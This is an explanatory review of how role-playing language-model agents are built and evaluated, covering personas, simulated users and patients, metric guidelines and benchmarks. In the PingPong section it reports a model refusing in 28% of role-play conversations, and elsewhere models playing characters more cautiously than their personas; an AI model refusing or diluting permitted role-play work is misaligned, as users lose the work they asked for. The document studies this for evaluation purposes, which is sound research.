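# Evaluating role-playing language-model agents

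## What role-playing agents are and what they are used for

A role-playing agent is a language model set up to speak, decide or act as a particular person or kind of person, such as a character from a novel, a survey respondent, a customer with a complaint or a cardiologist. Research on these agents grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People now use them for entertainment, social research, testing other AI systems and ordinary professional work. Evaluating an agent means finding out how well it does what its users want, which varies widely from user to user.

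### From a prompt to a character

The simplest way to make a role-playing agent is to write a one-sentence instruction for a language model. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) gives this example: "You are now a British nobleman; please answer the following questions elegantly." The text that goes into the model is the prompt, and the description of whom to play, here "a British nobleman", is the persona.

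One sentence is enough because of how language models produce text. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) used this mechanism to explain role-play in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. If a user asks the nobleman what he had for breakfast, the model is continuing a text that opens with a nobleman and a request for elegance. In the human writing the model learned from, such texts mention kippers more often than protein bars, so kippers are the more likely answer.

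The nobleman's breakfast was not decided in advance, though. Shanahan and colleagues liken the agent to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied the part. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model that has agreed to think of an object has not actually picked one. If the player gives up, sees the answer and then regenerates it, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies just as well. (They note that a model can avoid this by writing hidden notes to itself.) A second run might likewise have given the nobleman kedgeree for breakfast. An evaluator who reads one conversation has therefore sampled only one of the many that the same agent could have produced.

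Wang and colleagues call one-line personas superficially effective. The agent gets the character's voice right but tends to slip out of the role over a long conversation, when the scene changes, or when the character has to make a decision.

### The parts of an agent design

Developers have responded by building more around the model. The agent design is everything besides the base model that shapes the role: the persona text, memory, retrieval, planning steps and any fine-tuning.

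Developers have usually trained the model underneath a role-playing agent to be helpful, which makes some roles harder for it to play. Chen, Deng and Li (2024), in *The Oscars of AI Theater*, gave the example of a user who wants to talk to an enemy. The more helpful the model is, the worse it plays that role. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, tried to measure how much of a character comes from the model. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models from different providers play the characters from there. At 3,846 decision points, they also generated the action that the same model would produce without the persona. Each action received one of five labels for how hard the character was pushing, from giving way to crossing a line by force or deceit. In about three cases out of four, the model's default action was already within the range that the persona supported,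 and the persona changed the outcome in fewer than one case in five. Five labels are a coarse measure, since a persona can considerably change the wording of a reply without changing its label. Still, where the persona and the model's default differed, the model was usually more cautious, so a character's hesitation may come from the model rather than the author.

In *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, a review of evaluation practice, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) observed that persona text can range from one sentence to the log of a two-hour interview. The personas in the story experiment fall between those extremes. One describes Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter in a town that pumped its lake dry. It includes what she privately knows about a woman whose touch brings water, her persistence in investigating, and her goal of restoring the town's supply.

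Memory is a store of what has happened to the character. A model works only from the text in its current input, which has a maximum length, so a long history has to be stored elsewhere. In *DEBATE* (2025), each agent imitates one real participant in a group discussion. The agent's memory holds that participant's demographic profile, opening opinion, reasons for the opinion, and the public messages so far. The software updates it as new messages arrive.

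Retrieval searches such a store and copies only the relevant passages into the prompt. If a user asks the nobleman about his brother, the software fetches the passages about the brother. In *From Persona to Personalization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) noted that models with longer inputs could already take in whole novels without retrieval, which tends to break a persona into fragments. In planning steps, the model divides a goal into smaller ones and revises them as events happen. Some designs also give the agent tools to move about in a game or look something up.

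Fine-tuning trains the base model further, for example on a character's dialogue. It works well, but each new persona requires new data and another training run. A prompt can set a new persona immediately, though it takes up input space. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) described prompting as the predominant method, and the 2026 story characters still received their personas through prompts.

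### What people use them for

Portraying characters is the most popular use of role-playing agents. Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional, famous or user-created characters, had more than 25 million monthly active users and more than 18 million characters, according to a May 2025 report from Business of Apps that Wang and colleagues cite. Its users care about enjoying the conversation and about persona fidelity, which is how closely the agent's behaviour matches the persona's personality, knowledge and style.

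Researchers use agents as simulated participants in place of human subjects in experiments and surveys. Some represent a population, while others, called digital twins, each represent one person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as an agent built from one individual's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that individual would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that models do not tire, that researchers can survey them repeatedly, and that nobody is harmed if a scenario is dangerous.

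Developers use role-playing agents as simulated users to test other AI systems. The best-known setting is tau-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) for customer-service AI. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, explains that in tau-bench a language model plays a customer, following a written instruction that states the customer's goal. The AI system under test has to resolve the request in conversation, calling software tools and keeping to the company's policy. The tasks cover airlines, retail and telecoms. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer also has tools, and the system must talk the customer through using them.

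In professional work, users assign a model a role to get a better answer. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from real conversation logs in which users had assigned the model a role, and ran each request with and without it. They added instructions that a program could check. One request, for example, asked the model to write, as a cardiologist, an emergency-department guideline for acute heart failure without commas. Assigning the role lowered compliance with these instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. The depth of expert content, which another language model scored, rose by 18 to 20 points in four sizes of Qwen3.5, by less in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and hardly at all in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B. Whether the role helped depends on the model and on whether the user cares more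 about compliance or depth.

### Target and scale

Because the uses overlap, it helps to sort agents a second way. In the 2025 review, Chen and colleagues sort them by simulation target, which is either a specific individual or the shared characteristics of a group, and by simulation scale, which is either one agent alone or many that interact.

| | One agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual target** | A digital twin answering a survey | Twins of real participants discussing a topic together |
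| **Group target** | An agent answering as a typical first-time buyer | An artificial town whose residents are invented types |

The review is inconsistent about where some agents belong. It lists "personas" among the agents that focus on individuals, but a few lines later describes them as generalizing group characteristics. The axes are more useful than the labels because they show what an evaluator needs for a comparison. Evaluating an agent that imitates one person requires that person's own answers, while evaluating one that represents first-time buyers requires data on how those buyers vary, since no single buyer can prove it wrong. A system of many agents also has collective outcomes, such as how far an opinion spreads.

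### One customer, three verdicts

Evaluation is hard even for a single agent with a simple job. For example, a shop might test its new service chatbot by having a language model play a customer whose kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The customer wants a refund to the original card and will not take store credit.

The simulated customer begins with a well-written paragraph about the kettle, a visiting mother-in-law and a ruined pot of tea, and includes the order number. When the chatbot looks up the wrong order, the customer thanks it for its patience and repeats the number, and the refund goes through.

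A reader of the transcript finds the simulated customer vivid and gives it a high score for believability, which is an observer's impression that the behaviour could be a person's. A researcher compares the transcript with a file of the shop's real complaints and gives it a low score for human-likeness, because real customers there open with "kettle broken", leave out the order number until someone asks, and lose their temper over the wrong order. A program then checks the shop's database, finds the refund on the right card and records task success, which means the interaction reached its goal by a stated rule.

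None of the three has made a mistake, but the shop has learned little from the refund about how the chatbot will cope with the public, because the customer made the chatbot's job easy.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave their information too early and seldom pushed back when the system made an error. The system under test succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated users were more polite than human ones and asked more questions. The people in the 451-person study were playing customers from written instructions, with no purchase of their own at stake, so real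 customers may differ from simulated ones by more than these comparisons show.

### A few measurement ideas

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. If raters give the kettle customer 8 out of 10 for realism on Monday and again on Friday, the score is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of resemblance to real customers if the raters are rewarding lively prose. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about what is being studied. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Repairing faulty test items makes a benchmark more reliable, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that reliability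 is not the ultimate goal.

People do not always answer the same question the same way, so some researchers adjust accuracy scores for this. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that digital twins reached an accuracy of about 0.72 on Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 US respondents. It also reports an adjusted figure of 0.88, which is the accuracy divided by how closely the respondents matched their own earlier answers.

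A chance baseline is the score expected from guessing. On a yes-or-no question it is 50%, so 55% is a poor result. It can be higher on other scales. When Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on 19 new studies, the twins scored 0.748 for accuracy and random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information, so the persona added only 0.014.

Twins can also score high on accuracy but low on correlation. Peng and colleagues compute accuracy as 1 − (average gap ÷ range of the scale). On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin who answers 6 where the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether people who give higher answers have twins who give higher answers. If three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on the same scale and their twins answer 5, 4 and 3, the accuracy is 0.78 but the correlation is −1, because the twins' answers put the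 people in reverse order. In the 19 studies, the average correlation was about 0.20.

Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance as well. Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 replies as "in character". They agree on 82 of those and on 2 of the failures, which makes 84% agreement. Two raters who handed out 90 passes each at random would already agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

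κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Statisticians have never settled on what value is good enough.

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares the output of other models. It is cheap enough to label thousands of decisions, and Zhang and colleagues used one this way, calibrating it against human annotation. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a model judge for at least part of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings. Model judges make errors, so a result such as 90 passes out of 100 replies means little until someone has compared the judge's verdicts with those of careful human raters, using kappa or a similar agreement statistic.

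## Choosing measures from the agent and its task

The three verdicts on the simulated customer came from three different measures. Researchers have mostly chosen their measures study by study. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 review supplied the division by target and scale, tried to make the choice more systematic. They recorded which metrics earlier researchers had used for which kinds of agent and task, and based a two-step guideline on the patterns they found.

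### How the review was made

The reviewers searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and the ACL Anthology for papers from January 2021 to December 2024. The search found 1,676 papers, or 1,573 without duplicates. Two reviewers separately read every title and abstract, and a paper got a full reading if either thought it relevant. They kept 122 papers, in which a language model imitates human behaviour, does something like reasoning or decision-making, and can act in open-ended ways. They dropped papers that used the model only as a chatbot, an assistant or an evaluator, and papers whose agents chose from a fixed list of actions.

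The abstract describes a review of 1,676 papers, but the guideline is based on 122 of them. The search covered only papers containing the phrase "human behavior" and a word starting with "cognit", which favors papers on psychology over papers on fan fiction or nurse training.

Two authors then separately coded the same fifth of the papers and met to agree on categories. They split the remaining papers between them and checked each other's work, and a third author looked for discrepancies. They settled disagreements by discussion and report no kappa or similar statistic, so it is hard to know whether another team would put the same metric in the same category.

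### Attributes, tasks and families of metric

The coders sorted the contents of personas into six agent attributes. A simulated patient for training nurses could have all of them. Suppose a nursing school builds one called Walter, who had a hip replacement two days ago:

- **Demographic information:** he is 71 and a retired bus driver.
- **Psychological traits:** he is proud and easily embarrassed.
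- **Belief and value:** he thinks painkillers are for people who complain.
- **Activity history:** he has skipped both of his physiotherapy sessions.
- **Skill and expertise:** he can strip a diesel engine but could not name one of his tablets.
- **Social relationships:** his daughter wants him to move in with her, so he tells her, and anyone who might talk to her, that nothing hurts.

The nurse has to find out that he is in pain. (The hip itself has no obvious place among the six attributes, which is awkward for a patient.)

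The review also lists seven types of task. In two of them, researchers study the simulation itself. These are simulated individuals, such as the users of a website, and simulated societies, whose agents cooperate or compete. The other five use simulation to study or support something else: opinion dynamics (how political views form and change), decision making (what investors do), psychological experiments (how personality or emotion affects behaviour), educational training (simulated teachers and learners) and writing (simulated readers who help an author). Walter fits best under educational training, although he is neither a teacher nor a learner.

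Finally, the coders grouped the metrics into seven families.

| Family | What the metrics cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the agent carries out a task | Accuracy of a prediction |
| Psychological | People's responses to the agent, or the agent's own apparent personality and emotions | Score on the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire |
| External alignment | Match with outside facts, or with human behaviour and judgement | Agreement between the model's ratings and people's |
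| Internal consistency | Match between the persona and the behaviour | Whether a shy character acts shyly |
| Social and decision-making | Dealings with others, and their effects | Number of conflicts in a simulated town |
| Content and textual | Quality, style and variety of the text | Similarity to a reference text |
| Bias, fairness and ethics | Stereotypes and extreme or unbalanced content | How far an agent exaggerates the traits of its group |

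Most of these families can provide both agent-oriented and task-oriented metrics. Agent-oriented metrics evaluate the agent regardless of its job, for example by checking that Walter still says he has a daughter ten minutes into the conversation. Task-oriented metrics evaluate how well the agent does its job, which for Walter is training nurses.

### The two lookups

In the guideline's first step, the evaluator looks up each of the persona's attributes and uses the metric families listed beside it as the agent-oriented metrics.

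| What the persona contains | Agent-oriented metrics |
|---|---|
| Demographic information | Psychological; internal consistency; external alignment |
| Psychological traits | Psychological; internal consistency; content and textual |
| Activity history, or skill and expertise | External alignment; internal consistency; content and textual |
| Belief and value | Psychological; bias, fairness and ethics |
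| Social relationships | Psychological; external alignment; social and decision-making |

In the second step, the evaluator looks up the task in the same way.

| Task | Task-oriented metrics |
|---|---|
| Simulated individuals | Psychological; performance; internal consistency |
| Simulated society, or decision making | Social and decision-making; performance; psychological |
| Opinion dynamics | Performance; external alignment; bias, fairness and ethics |
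| Educational training, psychological experiments, or writing | Psychological; performance; content and textual |

An appendix lists the metrics in each family, the paper that used each one, and whether a program, a person or a language model did the scoring.

The seven tasks lead to only four different sets of families, and all four include performance metrics. The second lookup therefore distinguishes the tasks less than you would expect from its length.

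A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues filled almost all of the rows by counting which families earlier researchers had used most often, and such a count only shows what researchers usually do. Researchers may give agents a personality questionnaire because it is familiar and takes a minute to run, and its popularity would not be evidence that the answers predict what the agent does. Bean and colleagues found gaps in construct validity, which is a reason not to assume that common practice is sound.

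The counts are also small, and they do not always match the tables. Under demographic information, the appendix has seven entries for internal consistency, six for bias, six for content and textual metrics, five for psychological metrics and two for external alignment, but the lookup table recommends external alignment and leaves out bias. The mismatch remains when papers are counted instead of entries, since five papers measured bias and two measured external alignment. The row for skill and expertise is based on four entries from two papers. The appendix also attributes a measure of simulated markets, the "converged price", to a paper on finite-element methods for the transport equation, which is presumably a mistake in the references.

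The row for social relationships is not based on any entries. The review found no established agent-oriented metric for them, so it drew the row's metrics from social exchange theory, which explains relationships as a series of reciprocal exchanges. The review discloses this in the text, but the table still presents the row as a list of frequently used metrics. The theory makes it sensible to look at what people give and get, but it is less clear why it should lead to these three families and not, say, to internal consistency. Walter would be inconsistent, and fail as a character, if he hid his pain from his daughter in one conversation and complained to her in the next.

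### A good example and a flawed one

Chen and colleagues illustrated their guideline by comparing it with two existing papers. Their good example is *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023), in which agents lived in an artificial town and human raters judged how believable their interview answers were. The agents had demographic information, an activity history and social relationships, and the task was a simulated society. Chen and colleagues matched the interview topics to four agent-oriented families of metrics. For the task, they matched response accuracy to performance metrics, the formation of relationships to psychological metrics, and the spread of information and coordination between agents to social and decision-making metrics. They concluded that the choice of measures "perfectly aligns" with their guideline and took this as a sign that the study is robust.

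The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Park and colleagues chose their metrics two years before the guideline came out, and Chen and colleagues derived the guideline partly from that study. The labels also differ between the case study and the appendix. The case study puts questions about self-knowledge under both "content and textual" and "internal consistency", those about memory and plans under "internal consistency", those about reactions under "external alignment", and those about reflections under "psychological". The appendix treats all five topics as parts of a single metric, believability, under "external alignment". The formation of relationships is "psychological" in the case study but "social" in the appendix. With the appendix's labels, the town would lack three of the four agent-oriented families and its psychological task metric, so the match would be poor.

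The flawed example is *A Generative Social World for Embodied AI*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its agents had demographic attributes, an activity history, psychological traits and social relations, and they planned routes and ran election campaigns. The paper measured how often they arrived, how long they took and how well their campaign strategies aligned. It included no agent-oriented metric, so readers could not tell whether these attributes made any difference. Under the guideline, the paper's two tasks, opinion dynamics and decision making, called for five families of metrics.

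This criticism is fair, but the evidence offered for it does not quite support it. Chen and colleagues quote a reviewer's complaint that the submission "performs almost no quantitative experiments" and that the benchmark could not cover many current methods. The reviewer was asking for more experiments and, in the quoted passage, did not mention missing agent-oriented metrics.

To test the guideline properly, researchers would give it and the same agent to several teams, then check whether the teams chose similar metrics and whether those metrics predicted how well the agent did its job. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

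### Choosing measures for a simulated patient

When the nursing school applies the guideline to Walter, the guideline selects all seven families of measures. His six attributes account for six of them, and educational training adds performance. If the school deletes the line about painkillers, the belief and value row no longer applies and the guideline no longer selects bias, although a model could still portray Walter as a caricature of a 71-year-old bus driver.

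The school's main choice is therefore among the metrics within each family, and it has only the appendix to guide it. Some of the metrics there suit Walter well. A check on the consistency of information would catch a change from a daughter to a son halfway through the shift. A check on factual accuracy would catch a wound on the wrong hip, and a rating of tone would show whether he talks like a proud man or recites medical information.

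The entries for educational training are less useful. Ten of the 18 are psychological, and five of those come from a single study of AI tutors for deaf and hard-of-hearing learners. These five measure how intelligent, enjoyable, trustworthy and useful the tutor seemed to learners and how connected they felt to it. They are good measures for a tutor, but Walter doesn't need to be enjoyable.

The school most needs to know whether nurses who practise on Walter become better at finding hidden pain. The closest measure in the appendix is a scale of non-cognitive skills, from a study that simulated social life. Researchers can measure training effects directly, as *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) does in a randomized study of more than 90 novice counsellors. *EmoPatient* (2026) says that prospective and randomized studies of simulated patients in medical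 education have reported measurable benefits for clinical decision-making.

The school also needs to know whether Walter is difficult enough. *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), which describes a system for training counsellors, notes that language models, especially those trained on human feedback, struggle to play resistant or deceptive patients, although trainees need practice with such patients. Comparisons with real people on tau-bench showed the same fault in simulated customers. A Walter who admits to his pain at the first question could score well for coherence, accuracy and enjoyment while teaching nurses that asking once is enough.

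Walter's mood should also change as the nurse gains or loses his trust. *EmoPatient*, a paper on palliative care, notes that evaluations of existing patient simulators generally do not make emotional change a main target. The review's appendix lists a metric for how emotions change over time, but under psychological experiments, so someone looking up educational training would not see it.

Finally, external alignment should lead the school to compare Walter with real patients, but it doesn't guarantee this because the family also includes believability ratings, which need no real patients. *PSI-Bench* (2026), for example, does use human data. It scores simulated patients with depression by how closely they match a human reference, and its results agreed strongly with the judgements of mental health professionals. It also revealed differences from real patients that earlier work had not explored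 much. The school could use the same method, though it would need its own recordings of people after surgery.

Medical educators were assessing simulated patients long before language models could play them. *Beyond Prompt* (2026), which simulates patients with cognitive impairment, cites one such instrument, the 2004 Maastricht Assessment of Simulated Patients. The review covers only papers on language-model agents, so its tables do not point readers to instruments like this one.

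Chen and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They say the two steps may need repeating, since early results may lead a designer to change the agent, the task or the metrics. They also write that no single metric can serve all role-playing agents, and that existing metrics may not be enough for specialized uses. This is reasonable, and a school that tried Walter on a few experienced nurses would soon notice that he confesses too early. But it would learn this from the nurses' knowledge of their job, with little help from the lookups. The guideline is more useful for preventing omissions like the one in the route-planning paper, which left out a whole side of the evaluation.

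### Other ways to sort metrics

The seven families mix what an evaluator wants to know with how the evaluator finds out. External alignment includes both raters' impressions and comparisons with human data, but other comparisons with human data are under performance, including a test of how accurately agents reproduced real people's survey answers. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of language-model agents in general, puts the objective of an evaluation and its process on separate axes. The process includes whether the agent responds to fixed inputs or interacts with users, and whether the data are real or synthetic.

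The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen et al., 2024) separates role-playing capability from persona fidelity. Capability belongs to the model and its surrounding software, whatever the persona, and includes conversational ability and the understanding of emotions. Fidelity is how well the agent matches a particular persona, including its beliefs and decisions. The distinction helps locate the source of a problem. If every patient the school builds confesses too early, the model or the software is probably at fault, but if only Walter does, the school should check his persona text first.

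In *The Oscars of AI Theater*, also from 2024, Chen and colleagues sort metrics into human assessment, comparison with a reference, and scoring by a language model. They recommend a combination because no single metric is enough. In their January 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues group evaluation methods by role knowledge, broader role-playing ability, consistency and the user's point of view. Their examples include benchmarks that score a character's appeal, which matters far more in a companion app than on a surgical ward.

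The most helpful scheme for judging how much a result proves comes from research on simulated societies. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews 35 simulations and classifies their validation methods as external or internal, and as subjective or objective. External validation uses something outside the simulation, such as real data or human judges, while internal validation examines the simulation itself. Subjective validation relies on judgement, and objective validation on measurement or statistical tests. Asking nurses whether Walter seems real is external and subjective. Comparing his transcripts with those of real patients is external and objective. Rewording his persona slightly and checking whether he still hides his pain is internal and objective. This last test can show that his behaviour is stable, but not that it is realistic.

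The same review points out that there is often no single correct action for a given profile. If someone asks Walter how his hip feels, he could change the subject, make a joke or say "fine", and all three would be in character. The review also quotes a standard from the older literature on simulation, that a model needs the accuracy "required for the model's intended purpose". By that standard, Walter can make mistakes about diesel engines as long as he accurately shows how proud people hide pain.

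Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, divide the checks on simulated participants more finely. Some researchers check whether the agents reproduce the direction of an experimental effect, and others check its size. Some compare individual answers or whole distributions of answers, ask people to tell the agents' answers from human ones, compare the results with a theory, or ask an expert whether they look right. Hullman and colleagues argue that success on such checks in one setting cannot rule out systematic bias in another, so a school that had validated its software on hip patients would still have to check it on stroke patients.

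### Guidelines since 2025

The newer guidelines mostly cover what researchers should report and leave them to choose the metric. *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) has 14 core items for studies in the behavioural and social sciences. Researchers state the exact model version, the settings, the prompts, whether the model remembered earlier sessions, and how people checked its output, including agreement statistics if several people checked it. Optional items cover whether the model might have been trained on the test material and whether it might behave differently across groups or languages. GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel* lists 80 researchers, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the checklist in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Completing every item would make a school's evaluation of Walter much easier to repeat, but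 the school could still be measuring only how much the nurses enjoyed him.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* is a health care checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every type of study. The guideline emphasizes human oversight and transparency.

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to the choice of metric because it begins with the task and the population. It reviews 63 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 that used personas. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population, 35% discussed whether the personas were representative, and only three papers dealt with health care populations. Its checklist covers the application, the population, the source of the data, ecological validity (how well the experiment reflects real conditions), reproducibility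 and how far the results generalize. The question about population is useful for the nursing school because Walter alone cannot show how patients on the ward vary, and a set of twenty patients should include more than proud old men.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) comes from another field but includes a step that the two lookups lack. Under these guidelines, researchers who use human validation should define the construct they are measuring and describe the instrument, and those who replace people with models should justify the replacement. The nursing school might define its construct as the ability to detect pain that a patient denies. It would then need patients who deny their pain, others who have none, and a record of which ones each nurse identified correctly.

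## Building test material for character portrayal

A novel gives test designers a record of what its characters said and did, but most of what users ask a character is not in the book. For example, nobody in *Pride and Prejudice* asks Mr Darcy for a pancake recipe, so the test's designer has to decide what a good answer from him would be. Researchers have tried several ways of deciding this.

### Reference answers, reward models and interviews

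Three formats were in use by 2024, and later tests still borrow from them. In RoleBench, the agent receives a character description and a question. Some questions concern the character's life, and others are ordinary tasks such as converting a decimal number to binary. The agent replies in character, and a program compares the reply with a reference answer. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) still used this method in *RoleCDE* to check a model they had trained. They scored replies with ROUGE, which compares two texts by counting shared words (ROUGE-1), counting shared pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2), or finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both (ROUGE-L).

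Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning. Suppose the reference for a boastful character is "I have never lost a fight". The reply "Nobody ever beat me" shares no words with it, while "I have never won a fight" shares five of its six. The references are also a problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoSER* that language models wrote RoleBench's data, so a high score may partly show that one model sounds like another.

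CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, has 77 characters and 1,785 dialogues. The agent receives a character profile and the conversation so far, then writes the next line. A reward model trained on human ratings scores the line by predicting how people would rate it. Many different replies can score well because they don't have to match a reference, but the scores are less dependable for kinds of characters that the human raters never saw.

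InCharacter, also from 2024, tests agents with a personality interview. The agent receives its persona and answers questions adapted from a questionnaire such as the Big Five Inventory. A language model converts the answers into trait scores, which count as correct if they match the personality on record for the character. When Wang and colleagues ran the test in 2025, GPT-4o matched 76.5% of individual traits but the whole profile for only 32.6% of characters.

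An interview shows how a character describes himself, which may differ from how he acts. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models kept answering direct questions in line with the persona while their unprompted behaviour moved away from it. An agent that drifts this way would still do well in an interview.

### Questions that a program can mark

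*Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) introduces RPEval, a benchmark designed to need no judge. The agent receives a character description and one message from another character. It must then name its character's emotion from a list of 13, answer yes or no to a proposal, or reply without revealing anything its character could not know. A program checks the emotion, the yes-or-no answer, or whether the reply contains telltale keywords.

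GPT-4o wrote the characters and scenarios. In February 2025, volunteers supplied the answer key for emotions and decisions by replying as the character, with about five replies per scenario. A yes-or-no item was kept only if more than 70% of its volunteers agreed, or at least four out of five. After filtering, 9,018 of the 18,850 scenarios remained. Filtering makes the key more reliable, but it also removes the often interesting cases where sensible readers disagree about what a character would do.

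In one item, a visitor asks Ilya Petrov, a monk in a remote Russian monastery in 1125, who directed the film *Inception*. GPT-4o's monk remarked that this was far beyond their time and then named Christopher Nolan. Gemini 1.5 Pro's monk furrowed his brow and stared. GPT-4o passed 5.8% of these items, Gemini 59.8%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a far smaller model, 48.1%. On decisions the order was quite different, with Gemini at 73.9%, GPT-4o at 71.4% and Llama at 29.6%. (Guessing would earn 50%, so Llama's score probably reflects something besides bad judgement, perhaps answers that the program could not read.)

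Gemini's published average is 62.2% and GPT-4o's is 44.4%. These averages weight the three categories equally, although only 241 of the 9,018 items test forbidden knowledge. If every item counted equally, the scores would be about 67% and 65%. Neither weighting is wrong, but a reader who sees only the average would draw very different conclusions depending on which one was used.

For characters from books, the correct answers can come from the story itself. In LifeChoice (2024), the agent receives a biography, a situation and several options, and the right answer is the character's original choice, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). A model trained on the novel may remember what happened, which is one reason some researchers remove character names.

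### Conversations and scenes

A single reply cannot show how a character copes with a persistent questioner. *PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) has one language model interrogate another. The model playing the character receives only a character card, while the interrogator receives only a situation, such as an instruction to convince the character that he is a bot. In the first version, one model both interrogated and judged, and it could read the card. Gusev separated the two roles, partly because real users rarely have a character's full description.

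Pairing eight characters with eight situations gives 64 conversations and 288 replies to judge, about 4.5 per conversation. Two model judges rate each reply for character consistency, entertainment and fluency, without a reference answer. The interrogator's questions are new on every run, so a model cannot have memorized them, but each model faces a slightly different test.

The scoring rules affected which model ranked first. In English, Claude 3 Opus had the highest raw score, 4.71 out of 5, but its replies were about two and a half times as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a length penalty, Opus fell to 4.56 and Sonnet led with 4.65. Gusev reports refusals in a separate column. Sonnet refused to answer in 28% of its conversations, so someone who only wanted to chat with a game character might not consider it the best model. PingPong is also a weak test of fidelity to anything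 in the original story that the card leaves out, and its interrogator may be easier to deal with than a person, as the simulated customers were.

*CoSER* contains 29,798 conversations taken from 771 well-known books, and its test uses 200 of them, all from the final tenth of their books. The model under test plays every character in the scene. For each one, it receives the setting, the character profiles and that character's motivation, and it writes speech, actions and private thoughts that the other characters cannot read. A second model chooses who speaks next, and a third supplies events in the surroundings. The scene ends when the second model stops it or after 20 turns.

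A model judge then reads the new scene beside the original and lists its flaws, each with a severity from 1 to 5. It does this separately for human-like behaviour, fidelity to the characters, quality of the storyline and consistency with the book. The score for each is

100 − 5 × (sum of the severities) + 1.5 × (number of turns)

The last term is there because longer scenes have more room for mistakes. A 12-turn scene with flaws of severity 2, 3 and 5 would score 100 − 50 + 18, or 68.

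Re-enactment exposes faults that other formats would miss. *ACTOR* (2026), which still used this test in November 2026, has a scene where Qwen 2.5 7B makes the character Tommaso address himself by name. Soon he and the other character are describing almost the same handshake instead of discussing the design of a dome. But since one model plays every character, it can be hard to tell whether Tommaso is played badly or the other character gives him too little to respond to. The judge also counts departures from the original conversation as flaws, even though a character might plausibly have said something else. Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting the scene with the first few lines from the book. With three original lines, the gap between a large and a small Qwen 2 model shrank from 11.5 points to 8.8.

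### Choosing between the role and good conduct

A model playing a villain can sound villainous and still make decent choices. Lai and colleagues built RoleCDE to measure how often this happens. They took 8,000 one-line personas and had GPT-4o expand each into a full profile with a scenario. For each scenario, GPT-4o then wrote "alignment" values, meaning what a conscientious person would care about, and an opposing value for the role. Human reviewers checked the results, which left 7,957 roles, each with an easy, a medium and a hard dilemma.

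The agent receives the profile, the scenario, both sets of values and two options. It must choose one and explain why. RoleCDE has no correct answer in the usual sense. A model judge sorts each response into one of four types:

- **Role-following:** the agent takes the role's side without weighing the other.
- **Role-compromise:** it weighs both sides and takes the role's.
- **Alignment-compromise:** it weighs both sides and takes the conscientious one.
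- **Alignment-following:** it takes the conscientious side without weighing the role's.

The main score, the decision bias ratio, is the share of all decisions that fall into the first two types. Of the 17 models in the June 2026 paper, five took the role's side more than half the time. GPT-4.1 did so most often, at 58.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 least, at 12.6%. About 69% of Haiku's decisions were alignment-compromises, so it usually considered the role's interests before rejecting them. (GPT-5.1's ratio of 24.6% is doubtful because its four shares add up to only 85%.) Harder dilemmas made little difference. The results broadly fit what Zhang and colleagues found with their interrupted stories, where models tended to play characters more cautiously than the persona suggested.

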